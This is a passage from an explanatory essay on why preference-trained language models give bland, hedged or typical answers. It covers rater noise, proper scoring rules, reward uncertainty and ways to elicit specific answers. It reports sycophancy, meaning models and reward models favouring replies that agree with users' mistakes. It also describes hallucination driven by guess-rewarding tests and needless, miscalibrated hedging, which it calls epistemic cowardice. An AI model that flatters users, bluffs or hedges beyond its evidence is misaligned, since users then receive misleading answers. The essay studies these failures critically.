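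They also tried to change which metaphors a model uses most. They trained a small base model on about a thousand example answers, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they asked the trained model for a metaphor about time, it chose a river 48% of the time and did not use the sandwich. It started using the sandwich only after they included five to seven copies of the example in the training data. But adding a single example of a metaphor the model already tended to use made that metaphor more common.

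Base models can show the same habit without further training. Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before the start of a metaphor about time and let three base models finish it. One compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, and the other two compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. The metaphors were more varied with a plainer opening.

These experiments are the best evidence that human ratings aren't the main source of sameness, but they cover a narrow range. Fortier and colleagues studied five metaphor topics and did their extra training on one small model. The published series also end with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, whereas the makers of the most popular chatbots may rely more on human taste. The base models' training data may also include text written by chatbots, so the base models may already show some effects of earlier preference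 training.

Later training matters in some cases. Two DeepSeek models in the census came from the same base model, but one gave conventional answers and the other was the third most unusual of the 105. On average, the second model's answers were about a third as likely to match the other models' answers. Whether a model reasons before answering can matter too. Of the 25 models Parikh tested both ways, 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned first.

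### Familiar styles and empty ratings

A reward model can also favour or penalize answers that resemble a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a panel of others, then checked whether answers that sounded more like that model got higher rewards. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, although they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Some were positive and others negative.

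Fein and colleagues compared each model with the panel, which removed most of what makes a text sound ordinary to all the models, so their result isn't another measurement of typicality bias. A reward model with the fault they measured would teach a language model to imitate one style, but that style could be strange.

Some ratings may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person had given to identical or nearly identical exchanges. In one dataset, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in another 36% did. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

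If careless ratings are random, they should weaken the pressure on a model. In the earlier example with $\beta = 5$, training turned a 73% preference into odds of 148 to 1. If a quarter of the raters had clicked at random, the preference would have been about 67% and the odds 37 to 1. This noise keeps the model closer to where it started, so it can preserve tendencies the model already had but doesn't create new ones.

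Real raters' inconsistency is partly systematic, though. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters judged requests to be less harmful, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. People who have no settled view may also go by whatever is easiest to notice, such as a familiar phrase or a tidy layout. Their ratings could then strengthen typicality bias. Such ratings also make it harder to measure differences in taste, because two raters who disagree might each answer differently if asked again.

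### Flattery when the judge's view is known

Users often reveal what they want to hear. Someone who writes "I think the answer is Sydney, but I'm not sure" gives the model a hint, much as the employee in Prendergast's theory had heard what her boss believed. Researchers call agreeing with a user against the evidence *sycophancy*.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes this worse. They divide the possible replies to a mistaken user into those that agree with the mistake and those that correct it. Their result implies that

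$$\frac{\text{odds of agreeing after training}}{\text{odds of agreeing before}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{corrects}]}$$

where each average runs over the replies the starting model would give. If training is gentle, what matters is which group has the higher average reward. With stronger training, a few very successful replies can decide the outcome. Say every correction has a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and the tenth, a charming one, has 1.5. Corrections have the higher average reward. But with $\beta = 5$, the odds of agreeing rise about fifteenfold, so a model that used to agree 20% of the time now does so 79% of the time.

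To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or questions a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward.

They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies led to more flattery on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and to less on the others. So the same procedure can make a model more or less honest, depending on what the reward model has learned.

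Fein and colleagues found the same weakness under stricter conditions. They used only questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

A flattering model sides with the user instead of giving a middle answer. It can tell one user that a diet works and another that it doesn't, so its answers vary more from user to user. This fits the idea that a model takes a side when it can infer the judge's view. But these studies don't show that the model gives middle answers when the user gives no hint of their view. The raters may also have agreed with some of the mistakes themselves. Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies, but they haven't tested this.

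### An experiment to isolate the unknown judge

None of these studies varies what a model can tell about its judge while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this with two groups of raters whose tastes differ in a known way. For example, one group might want product reviews that give a firm verdict, and the other might want a list of pros and cons. Both groups would rate the same reviews from 1 to 10.

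The researchers then train three kinds of model from the same starting point. The first learns from one group's ratings only. The second learns from both groups' ratings, and each request is labeled with the kind of reader who will judge the review. The third learns from the same ratings as the second, but without the labels. Each possible cause of blandness would lead to different results across the three kinds of model.

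| Main cause of blandness | One group only | Both groups, labelled | Both groups, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the judge | That group's ideal | Each reader's ideal | A middle answer, if both groups tolerate it |
| Typicality bias | The familiar review | The familiar review | The familiar review |
| Habits from earlier training | The starting model's favourite | The starting model's favourite | The starting model's favourite |

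If the second model writes distinctive reviews and the third writes bland ones, uncertainty about the judge must be responsible, because the ratings are identical. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with groups whose tastes are further apart. Once the groups' ideals are far enough apart compared with the raters' tolerance, the third model should produce reviews that suit one group instead of a compromise. Explanations based on typicality bias or earlier habits would not predict that change.

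Ratings are better than comparisons here because comparisons would add a second reason for compromise, the Borda rule. The reviews should also be about equally probable under the starting model, so that the middle one doesn't start with an advantage. Asking raters to score some reviews twice would show how much of their disagreement is real rather than inconsistency in each rater's scores.

Even the first model may write nearly the same review every time, so the researchers would have to measure the reviews' average position separately from how much they vary. The labels should describe only what kind of review a reader likes. If they also revealed what she thought of the product, the second model might learn to flatter her.

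## When a cautious answer is right and when it is miscalibrated

Two estate agents each tell a seller that her house should fetch between £300,000 and £400,000. One has checked recent sales and found that similar houses nearby sold for prices across that range. The other privately expects £320,000, but she doesn't know whether the seller wants a flattering figure or a realistic one, so she gives a wide range that won't upset the seller either way. Both agents are hedging, but only the first agent's range is based on what the house might sell for.

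### A test for hedges

We can tell these hedges apart by asking whether the answer would change if the speaker learned exactly what the judge likes while the evidence stayed the same. The agent who checked the sales would give any seller the same range. The other agent would tell a realist £320,000 and might tell an optimist £390,000, so her range came from doubt about the seller, not about the house. As her £390,000 shows, a speaker who stops hedging doesn't necessarily become honest.

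The test applies to what the speaker claims and how confidently they claim it, not to the wording. A doctor can explain a diagnosis to a child in one sentence and to a colleague in a page without changing her mind about what is wrong.

The test misses people who are protecting themselves from something other than the judge's taste. The film critic who stays vague in case the film wins prizes would write the same line for any editor, and the economist who shades her forecasts already knows that her clients want accuracy. A better question for them is what they would do if nobody were going to score the answer, such as whether the critic would buy a ticket, or what price rise the economist would assume if she were buying a house.

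Researchers can run the test on a language model by asking the same question with different descriptions of the reader. If the claims change, the answers depend partly on the reader. Even if they don't, the caution may still have come from human raters, because training can make a model hedge for every reader if hedging pleased the raters. So it also helps to check how often the hedged answers are correct. An answer is *calibrated* if it expresses as much confidence as the evidence supports, so that claims made with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time. A model that puts "I'm not sure" in front of answers that are right 99% of the time is miscalibrated, whatever the cause.

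### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Whoever chooses the scoring rule can remove the motive to hedge. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. Under this rule, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% can expect an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for hedging at 50%.

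| Reported chance of rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Her honest belief is the best report. If she believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$, her expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term depends only on how unpredictable the weather is to her, so her report can't change it. The second term is zero only when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a score function *strictly proper* when the honest report has a better expected score than any other, as it does here. Under the Brier score, sounding 20 points less sure than she is worsens her expected score exactly as much as sounding 20 points more sure.

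Many reasonable-looking scores don't make honesty the best strategy. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is the plain gap between her forecast and the outcome instead of its square, her expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. She would do better to say that it will definitely rain.

Calibration alone doesn't make an answer useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier penalty of 0.21. A better-informed colleague who says "10%" on two-thirds of days and "70%" on the rest, and is also calibrated, has an average penalty of 0.13. So a forecaster who knows enough to make the more specific forecasts but still says "30%" every day gets a higher penalty than she needs to.

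The same idea can improve reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training treats a rater who is 51% sure that one answer is better the same as a rater who is 99% sure, because both picked the same answer. The paper recommends also collecting raters' confidence and training with a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

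All this assumes the forecaster cares only about her average penalty. If she also wants to win a contest or look skilled, she again has a reason to misreport.

### When guessing always pays

Most exams give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a student who has no idea should still guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models face the same incentive. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct, but a test that accepts only the exact date would give that answer no credit.

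Kalai and colleagues prove that when "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, it is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. They then looked at ten popular tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and under the tenth's grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

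A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Someone who is right with probability $p$ expects $p - L(1-p)$ points from answering, which is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if you are more confident than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
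| 9 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

A small penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which explains the research for a general audience, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. O4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but if a right answer earns one point, GPT-5-mini scores higher once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points.

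The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. It therefore proposes "open rubrics", which state the penalty for errors in the question itself. This removes one kind of uncertainty about the judge. When the penalty is hidden, no fixed confidence threshold is best for both lenient and strict graders. A model that answers when it is 60% sure, for example, will do well under a lenient grader and badly under a strict one. Stating the penalty lets a well-designed model adjust its threshold and do well under either.

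Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four made fewer errors but also got fewer questions right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

That is good evidence about the incentive, but it doesn't show how much developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, and current models differ widely. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In November the firm reported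 a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

These rates don't identify a cause. A high rate could come from training on tests that reward guessing, from poor estimates of which answers are reliable, or from a developer's decision that users would rather have a guess. It could also come from raters' preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so reward models learn to favour confidence over accuracy. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that a hedge lowered the scores of correct answers.

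The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it also isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per hundred. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply about 59 right and 5 wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 does better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon does better if it is more.

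### Choosing caution on purpose

A speaker can also give bad outcomes extra weight. The simplest way is to choose the answer whose worst possible score is highest. For the two equally likely judges with ideals at +2 and −2 and a tolerance of 1, that is the middle answer, which scores 0.14 with either judge. An answer at +2 has a higher expected score, 0.50, but scores almost nothing with the judge at −2.

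Even this depends on what "worst" means. If the speaker goes by each judge's average score over a coin toss, tossing a coin between the two extreme answers is safer than giving the middle one. She needs the middle answer only if she must guarantee a minimum score however the coin lands.

The worst-case rule can also let one harsh judge determine the choice. Suppose a generous examiner would give a bold essay 10 and a safe one 6, while a harsh examiner would give them 1 and 2. The worst-case rule favours the safe essay, even though it scores four marks lower with the generous examiner and only one mark higher with the harsh one. A student who wants to limit her regret, the marks she loses by not knowing her examiner, should write the bold essay, because her regret is then at most one mark, compared with four for the safe essay.

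A third approach is to subtract something for variance, the opposite of the small bonus that Carson and colleagues' scientists gave to projects on which reviewers disagreed. Hahami and colleagues show that the average, the worst case and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. In slightly different notation from theirs, the cautious value of an answer with uncertain score $r$ is

$$V_k = -\frac{1}{k}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-kr}\big]$$

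where $k$ measures caution. When $k$ is close to zero, $V_k$ is the expected score. As $k$ grows, low scores dominate the average inside the logarithm, and $V_k$ approaches the worst possible score. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, $V_k$ is exactly the mean minus $k/2$ times the variance, and people often use that as a shortcut in other cases too.

We can apply both versions to the judges at +2 and −2. The middle answer is always worth 0.14, because it has no variance.

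| Caution $k$ | Value of the answer at +2, full formula | Value of the answer at +2, variance shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.07 | −0.75 |

Under the full formula, the answer at +2 stays ahead of the middle until $k$ is about 5. Under the shortcut, it is already behind at $k = 3$, and at $k = 10$ its value is below the lowest score either judge could give. Hahami and colleagues warn about this fault, which arises because pleasant surprises increase variance as much as unpleasant ones do. Someone who penalizes variance heavily can therefore choose a bland answer that even a cautious person shouldn't want.

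The formula is meant for training language models when several reward models disagree about an answer. By default, $k$ is one divided by the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a developer who lets training move the model further also discounts uncertain rewards more. If training hardly moves the model, the plain average is good enough. The worst-case rule suits a developer who thinks the reward model could be wrong in almost any way. But it uses only the lowest score, and it can reportedly do worse than the average when the reward models are few or make the same mistakes.

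With its signs reversed, the formula rewards uncertainty instead of penalizing it. Hahami and colleagues derive this version too, from different assumptions. Penalizing uncertainty is therefore the developer's choice, usually made because training tends to reinforce answers that the reward model overrates.

### Noise in the score and differences in taste

Whether a discount makes sense depends heavily on why the scores vary. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave noticeably different scores to the same reply about who created Superman. The raters were also the same, so the differences were errors.

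A simulation with three possible answers illustrates the danger of trusting uncertain scores. The worst answer's score is also the hardest to estimate, so by chance it sometimes looks like the best. In 1,000 simulated rounds of scoring, a program that trusted the estimates had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking among the three at random. A program that took account of how unreliable each estimate was did worse than random 0.15% of the time.

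This caution need not lower the average result. In an earlier simulation with 1,000 options, *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) found that it reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 while the mean stayed at 4.64. The benefit nearly disappeared when all the estimates were about equally unreliable.

Allowing for noise is often good estimation. If one score in a thousand is far above the rest and comes from an unreliable measurement, it is probably too high, and even someone who cares only about the average should mark it down. The economist makes the same adjustment when her research suggests house prices will rise by 4% and she expects 2%.

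Differences in taste should be treated differently from errors in scoring. If half of all readers would give a daring story a 10 and the other half a 2, its true average is 6, and that score doesn't need to be corrected downward. In some of their experiments, Banerjee and colleagues treat the two cases alike. They had language models stand in for a diverse population and give a range of scores for the beauty of a text, with a wider range where people would disagree strongly. Their method then keeps the trained model closer to its starting behavior on the texts with the widest ranges, so it will discourage daring, divisive writing even if the average score is excellent.

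They also prove that their cautious method is less likely than the ordinary one to make a model worse than it was at the start. They don't prove that it gives better results on average, and the proof assumes that the cautious method puts tighter limits on how much the model can change, which lowers the risk by itself.

Caution about small majorities can make answers more varied. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, describe a "fragile consensus", in which a model settles on an answer whose lead over the alternatives is small enough to be due to chance. They train the model to do as well as possible against the least favourable preferences consistent with the data.

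Suppose 51% of raters prefer one logo to another, but with so few raters the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 56%. A model that always offers the logo most raters preferred is guaranteed to win only 46% of comparisons with any rival model, counting a tie as half a win when both offer the same logo. If it offers that logo 60% of the time and the other 40%, the guarantee rises to 47.6%. The cautious policy therefore offers both logos, whereas standard training would produce a model that offers the same one almost every time.

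The gain is small in this example, as expected with two nearly equal logos. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, their method had better worst-case results on every small test problem, and its summaries won five of six comparisons judged by outside language models. It did about as well as the comparison method on the original preferences.

### When the person asking wants caution

Caution is easiest to justify when a mistake would do irreversible harm. Suppose a forager shows an expert a mushroom, and the expert is 95% sure that it is edible. If a good supper is worth 1 point and a fatal one is worth −10,000, the forager should eat the mushroom only if the chance that it is safe is above 99.99%, so the expert should tell her to throw it away.

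He should still say 95% if she asks how likely it is to be edible. The possible harm is a reason for cautious advice, but it isn't evidence about whether the mushroom is edible. If he told her 50% to make sure she obeyed, she would believe something false, and once she found out that most of his "50%" mushrooms were harmless, she might ignore the next warning. He also doesn't need a special rule for caution, because the calculation already includes how bad dying would be. Armstrong recommends handling good reasons for caution this way.

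A special rule for caution is more useful when nobody trusts the score. A developer may suspect that a reward model has learned to overrate long answers, flattery or something no one has noticed yet. She can't estimate the harm from a fault she hasn't identified, so she may reasonably discount uncertain rewards or keep the model close to its starting point. But the same precaution will suppress some unusual answers that people would have liked.

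Caution also makes sense when one answer has to serve many people. A hospital that prints a single leaflet about a medicine should look for wording that both anxious and impatient patients will read and follow. But if the only compromise is one that neither group would finish reading, the hospital should print two leaflets.

A chatbot can write a separate answer for each person, so it usually has less reason to compromise than the hospital. The exception is when it can't tell its users apart and a bad answer could hurt some of them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that is best as a general policy.

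None of these reasons applies to someone who can discard what she doesn't like. Suppose a woman opening a café asks for ten possible names. If each of ten daring names has an independent one-in-ten chance of delighting her, there is a 65% chance that she will love at least one. She can reject the bad ones in a few seconds. Ten inoffensive names would have a higher average score, but the average doesn't matter because she needs only one name.

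A cautious answer also does little to help someone who has to decide soon. Suppose a tenant has until five o'clock to accept a flat, and asks a friend who knows the area. A balanced list of the flat's good and bad points wouldn't help her choose. The friend could say, "I'd take it. I'm about 60% sure, and the main risk is the noise on Friday nights." This answer is calibrated and specific, and it tells her what to check if she has time. The friend can mention the doubt and still make a recommendation, because the tenant has to accept or decline by five.

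### What developers say about hedging

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's explanation of the hallucination research says that indicating uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company's guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague. It is compatible with any size of penalty for errors, so it doesn't determine whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure.

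OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version organizes its guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and the update drops much of the detailed advice on style. Truthfulness about uncertainty rules out needless hedging as well as bluffing, since a model that expresses doubt about something it has good reason to believe is misreporting its uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions line by line and considers them similar in philosophy and practice, but he complains that many of the new examples are too easy to show what a model should do in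 difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and it counts needless caveats as a fault. It also says that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone is a breach of honesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". Claude may still decline to answer, but the constitution notes that a refusal doesn't have to be vague. A vague answer may leave someone thinking there is nothing more to know, when an open refusal would let them know to ask elsewhere.

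## Ways to get specific answers despite an uncertain judge

Even an honest speaker may give a bland answer if she can give only one and doesn't know who will score it. To avoid this, she can ask the judge what he wants, offer more than one answer, or choose between answers at random. Whoever runs the contest can also change how the scores are combined.

We can compare the speaker's own options using the two equally likely judges with bell-shaped scores and a tolerance of 1.

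| What the speaker does | Expected score, ideals at ±0.5 | Expected score, ideals at ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the best single answer | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Asks which judge she has, then answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Offers both ideals and lets the judge pick | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tosses a coin between the ideals | 0.80 | 0.50 |

### Asking the judge

A question is worth the difference between the first two rows, which is 0.12 when the ideals are close together and 0.50 when they are far apart. In general,

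$$\text{value of asking} = \sum_t p(t)\max_a s(a,t) \;-\; \max_a \sum_t p(t)\,s(a,t)$$

The first term uses the best answer for each judge type, and the second uses the best single answer for all of them. The value of asking is never negative, but it can be too small to justify the effort. If the judge at +2 has a 90% chance of marking, the speaker can score 0.90 without asking, so asking adds only 0.10.

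These figures assume that the judge's reply is always right. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the question is worth 0.20 with ideals at ±2 and 0.02 with ideals at ±0.5. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives a rule for an AI agent that must accept or reject an apparent change in a user's preferences, where the penalty for a wrong decision is one point. The agent should ask the user if its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance that the reply is wrong. If the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong and the user's replies are wrong 5% of the time, it should ask only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.05 points.

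Asking the reader helps with middle answers, because the speaker no longer needs an answer that suits several types of reader. It does little to reduce sameness, since a reader who gives the same reply every time may get the same answer every time.

*Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites evidence that one well-chosen question improves search results, but notes that language models still rarely ask one. Developers can train them to ask. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues start with a full user profile, generate questions that the profile answers, and remove the answers one at a time. The model then learns to reverse the process by asking questions that would fill the profile in again. This training made it significantly better at finding out what users wanted.

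Questions also change how people treat the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three responses, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who preferred to install her own lock might get a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the instructions said one week.

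| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because the assistant followed the preferences people had stated, while people who got no questions received options chosen at random. But a lock that arrives a week late is a mistake even if the lock itself suits the buyer. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of responses when the flaw was in a part the questions had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out flaws in the parts the questions had covered. People who were asked about installation, for example, seem to have assumed that the assistant had got it right.

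### Reward models for individual users

A model that remembers its users could avoid repeating questions. Fitting a separate reward model to each person would take too many ratings, so developers usually treat each user's taste as a mixture of a few common ones. Halpern and colleagues explain that a handful of ratings can then be enough to estimate a user's mixture.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models recognize what a particular person wants. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user hoped the answer would cover. A language model wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it. Human checkers found both kinds of answer good in general, but for fit to the user's wishes they rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

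The best reward model picked the fitting answer at most 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward models in this test knew nothing about the user, so they could do better than chance only because individual wishes overlap with what most people want, and perhaps because the checkers also found the fitting answers slightly more helpful. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

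Adding the user's past questions made the reward models less accurate. They did better when another program first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes, and were often more accurate than they had been without the questions. With a list of the user's actual wishes, they were nearly perfect. So reward models can score an answer against a person's wishes when given them, and the hard part is finding out what they are.

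Reward models designed for personalization scored only 49% to 68%. The test put some of them at a disadvantage, because they learn from several questions by the same person and Ma and colleagues had only one from each person.

Personalization, like asking the user questions, helps avoid middle answers. Its main danger is flattery, since a reward model fitted to one person can learn that she likes to hear she is right. Halpern and colleagues also warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It is safer to learn what kind of answer someone needs than what she would like to be true. An estate agent who asks whether a seller wants a quick sale or the highest price can use the reply honestly. If she asks what price the seller is hoping for, she may be tempted to repeat it as her own valuation.

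### Offering several answers

If the judge can pick from a set $S$ of answers, the speaker's expected score is

$$V(S) = \sum_t p(t)\max_{a\in S} s(a,t)$$

A second answer helps only with the judge types who prefer it to the first. Repeating the first answer adds nothing, so the speaker has a reason to offer something different.

Suppose again that the judge at +2 has a 90% chance of marking and the judge at −2 has a 10% chance. The speaker's first answer should be at +2. The second should be at −2, because adding it raises the set's expected score by 0.10, while adding the middle answer raises it by only 0.01. This is true even though the middle answer has a higher expected score on its own (0.14) than the answer at −2 (0.10). If the judge gave the set the average of its scores instead, the speaker should submit two copies of the answer at +2.

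Offering a set of several answers saves the judge from having to describe his taste, but it gives him more to read, and the set grows quickly. If readers differ on three separate yes-or-no matters, three questions will cover them, but a complete set needs eight answers. The reader must also be able to recognize the right answer. Someone naming a café can do that, but a patient who receives three diagnoses may pick the least frightening one.

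Language models need some help to produce a varied set of answers. Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, suggest asking a model for several responses and the probability of each, which they call *verbalized sampling*. They reason that when you ask for one joke, the most typical reply is the most typical joke, but when you ask for several, the most typical reply contains different jokes. They tested this on models from 2024 and 2025, scoring variety from 0 (identical meanings) to 100.

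| Task | One response at a time | A list of five | A list of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. But well over half of that gain came from simply asking for a list, and for jokes, adding probabilities helped very little. Human raters found the same for jokes, rating their variety on a scale from 1 to 4 at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems and stories, most of the improvement in their ratings came from the probabilities.

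Both kinds of list lowered the quality scores given by another language model, though the drop was smaller when larger models wrote the lists. Asking the model to reason before writing its list largely avoided the drop. Users can also ask for responses with a probability below a threshold such as 10%, which makes the responses even more varied.

This makes answers less alike, but it won't necessarily remove middle-of-the-road or vague ones, because a model can write five different essays without taking a side in any of them.

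Developers can also reward variety during training. Chung and colleagues, whose method Zhang and colleagues cite, gave extra weight to good stories that differed from others written for the same prompt. The trained model's stories were about as varied as a collection written by people, with little loss of quality. This training helps even users who ask for a single story, but it requires access to the model.

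### Choosing at random

With ideals at ±2, both judge types would prefer a coin toss between the extremes (0.50 each on average) to the middle answer (0.14). The coin toss gives the speaker an expected score no higher than always choosing the same extreme, so she should use it only if she cares about treating the two types equally or wants her answers to vary. With ideals at ±0.5, she should give the middle answer, because both types would prefer it.

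With more than two options, a *maximal lottery* sets the odds of choosing each one so that no other option or lottery would be expected to beat it in a majority vote. Among the nine figure skating judges, majorities preferred Honda to Weiss by 1 vote, Weiss to Tamura by 3 and Tamura to Honda by 1. The maximal lottery gives each skater a chance in proportion to the margin between the other two, which is 60% for Honda and 20% each for Weiss and Tamura.

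We can check this by comparing the lottery with Weiss. It picks Honda, who beats him by one vote, 60% of the time, and Tamura, who loses to him by three votes, 20% of the time. The expected margin is 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0, a tie. The lottery also ties with each of the other two skaters.

Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning finds this lottery when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the lottery mixes answers only when there is a cycle or a tie. In the residents' vote, it would always choose the skate park, and the 45 residents who wanted the lawn would have no chance of getting it.

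One way to serve people with less common preferences is to give each answer as often as people prefer it. Halpern and colleagues describe doing this by training several reward models whose combined choices match the public's, then picking one at random for each request. Over many requests, the answers will vary about as much as people's tastes do. This method also avoids middle answers if each reward model clearly favors one kind of answer.

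The main objection to choosing an answer at random is that each person still gets only one answer per request. Someone who asks for a bedtime story every night will get plenty she likes, but someone who asks once how to word a eulogy may get a version she hates, and knowing the odds were fair won't console her. Letting her ask again helps, because with an even chance each time, she has a 75% chance of getting the answer she wants within two tries. Random selection then works much like offering a set of answers that she reads one at a time.

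### Keeping the spread of scores

The speaker has little control over how a reward model or committee combines many opinions into one number, but whoever runs it can keep more of the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which a reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. The model can then distinguish an answer that everyone finds decent from one that half the raters love and half dislike, even if their average scores are the same.

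The researchers tested the method on preference data from raters with different instructions. Some had been told to choose the more helpful answer, and others to choose the one that better avoided helping with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without being told which instructions each rater had followed. When the researchers penalized answers with a wide range of scores, the reward model was much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

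This experiment used disagreement as a reason for caution. A publisher looking for unusual novels could use the same estimates to find manuscripts that some readers would love. Keeping the distribution lets a developer avoid middle answers, but she still has to decide how to treat disagreement.

Estimating the distribution is difficult if each rater makes only one comparison, because a single vote doesn't record how strongly the rater feels. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the time raters take to choose could give a clue.

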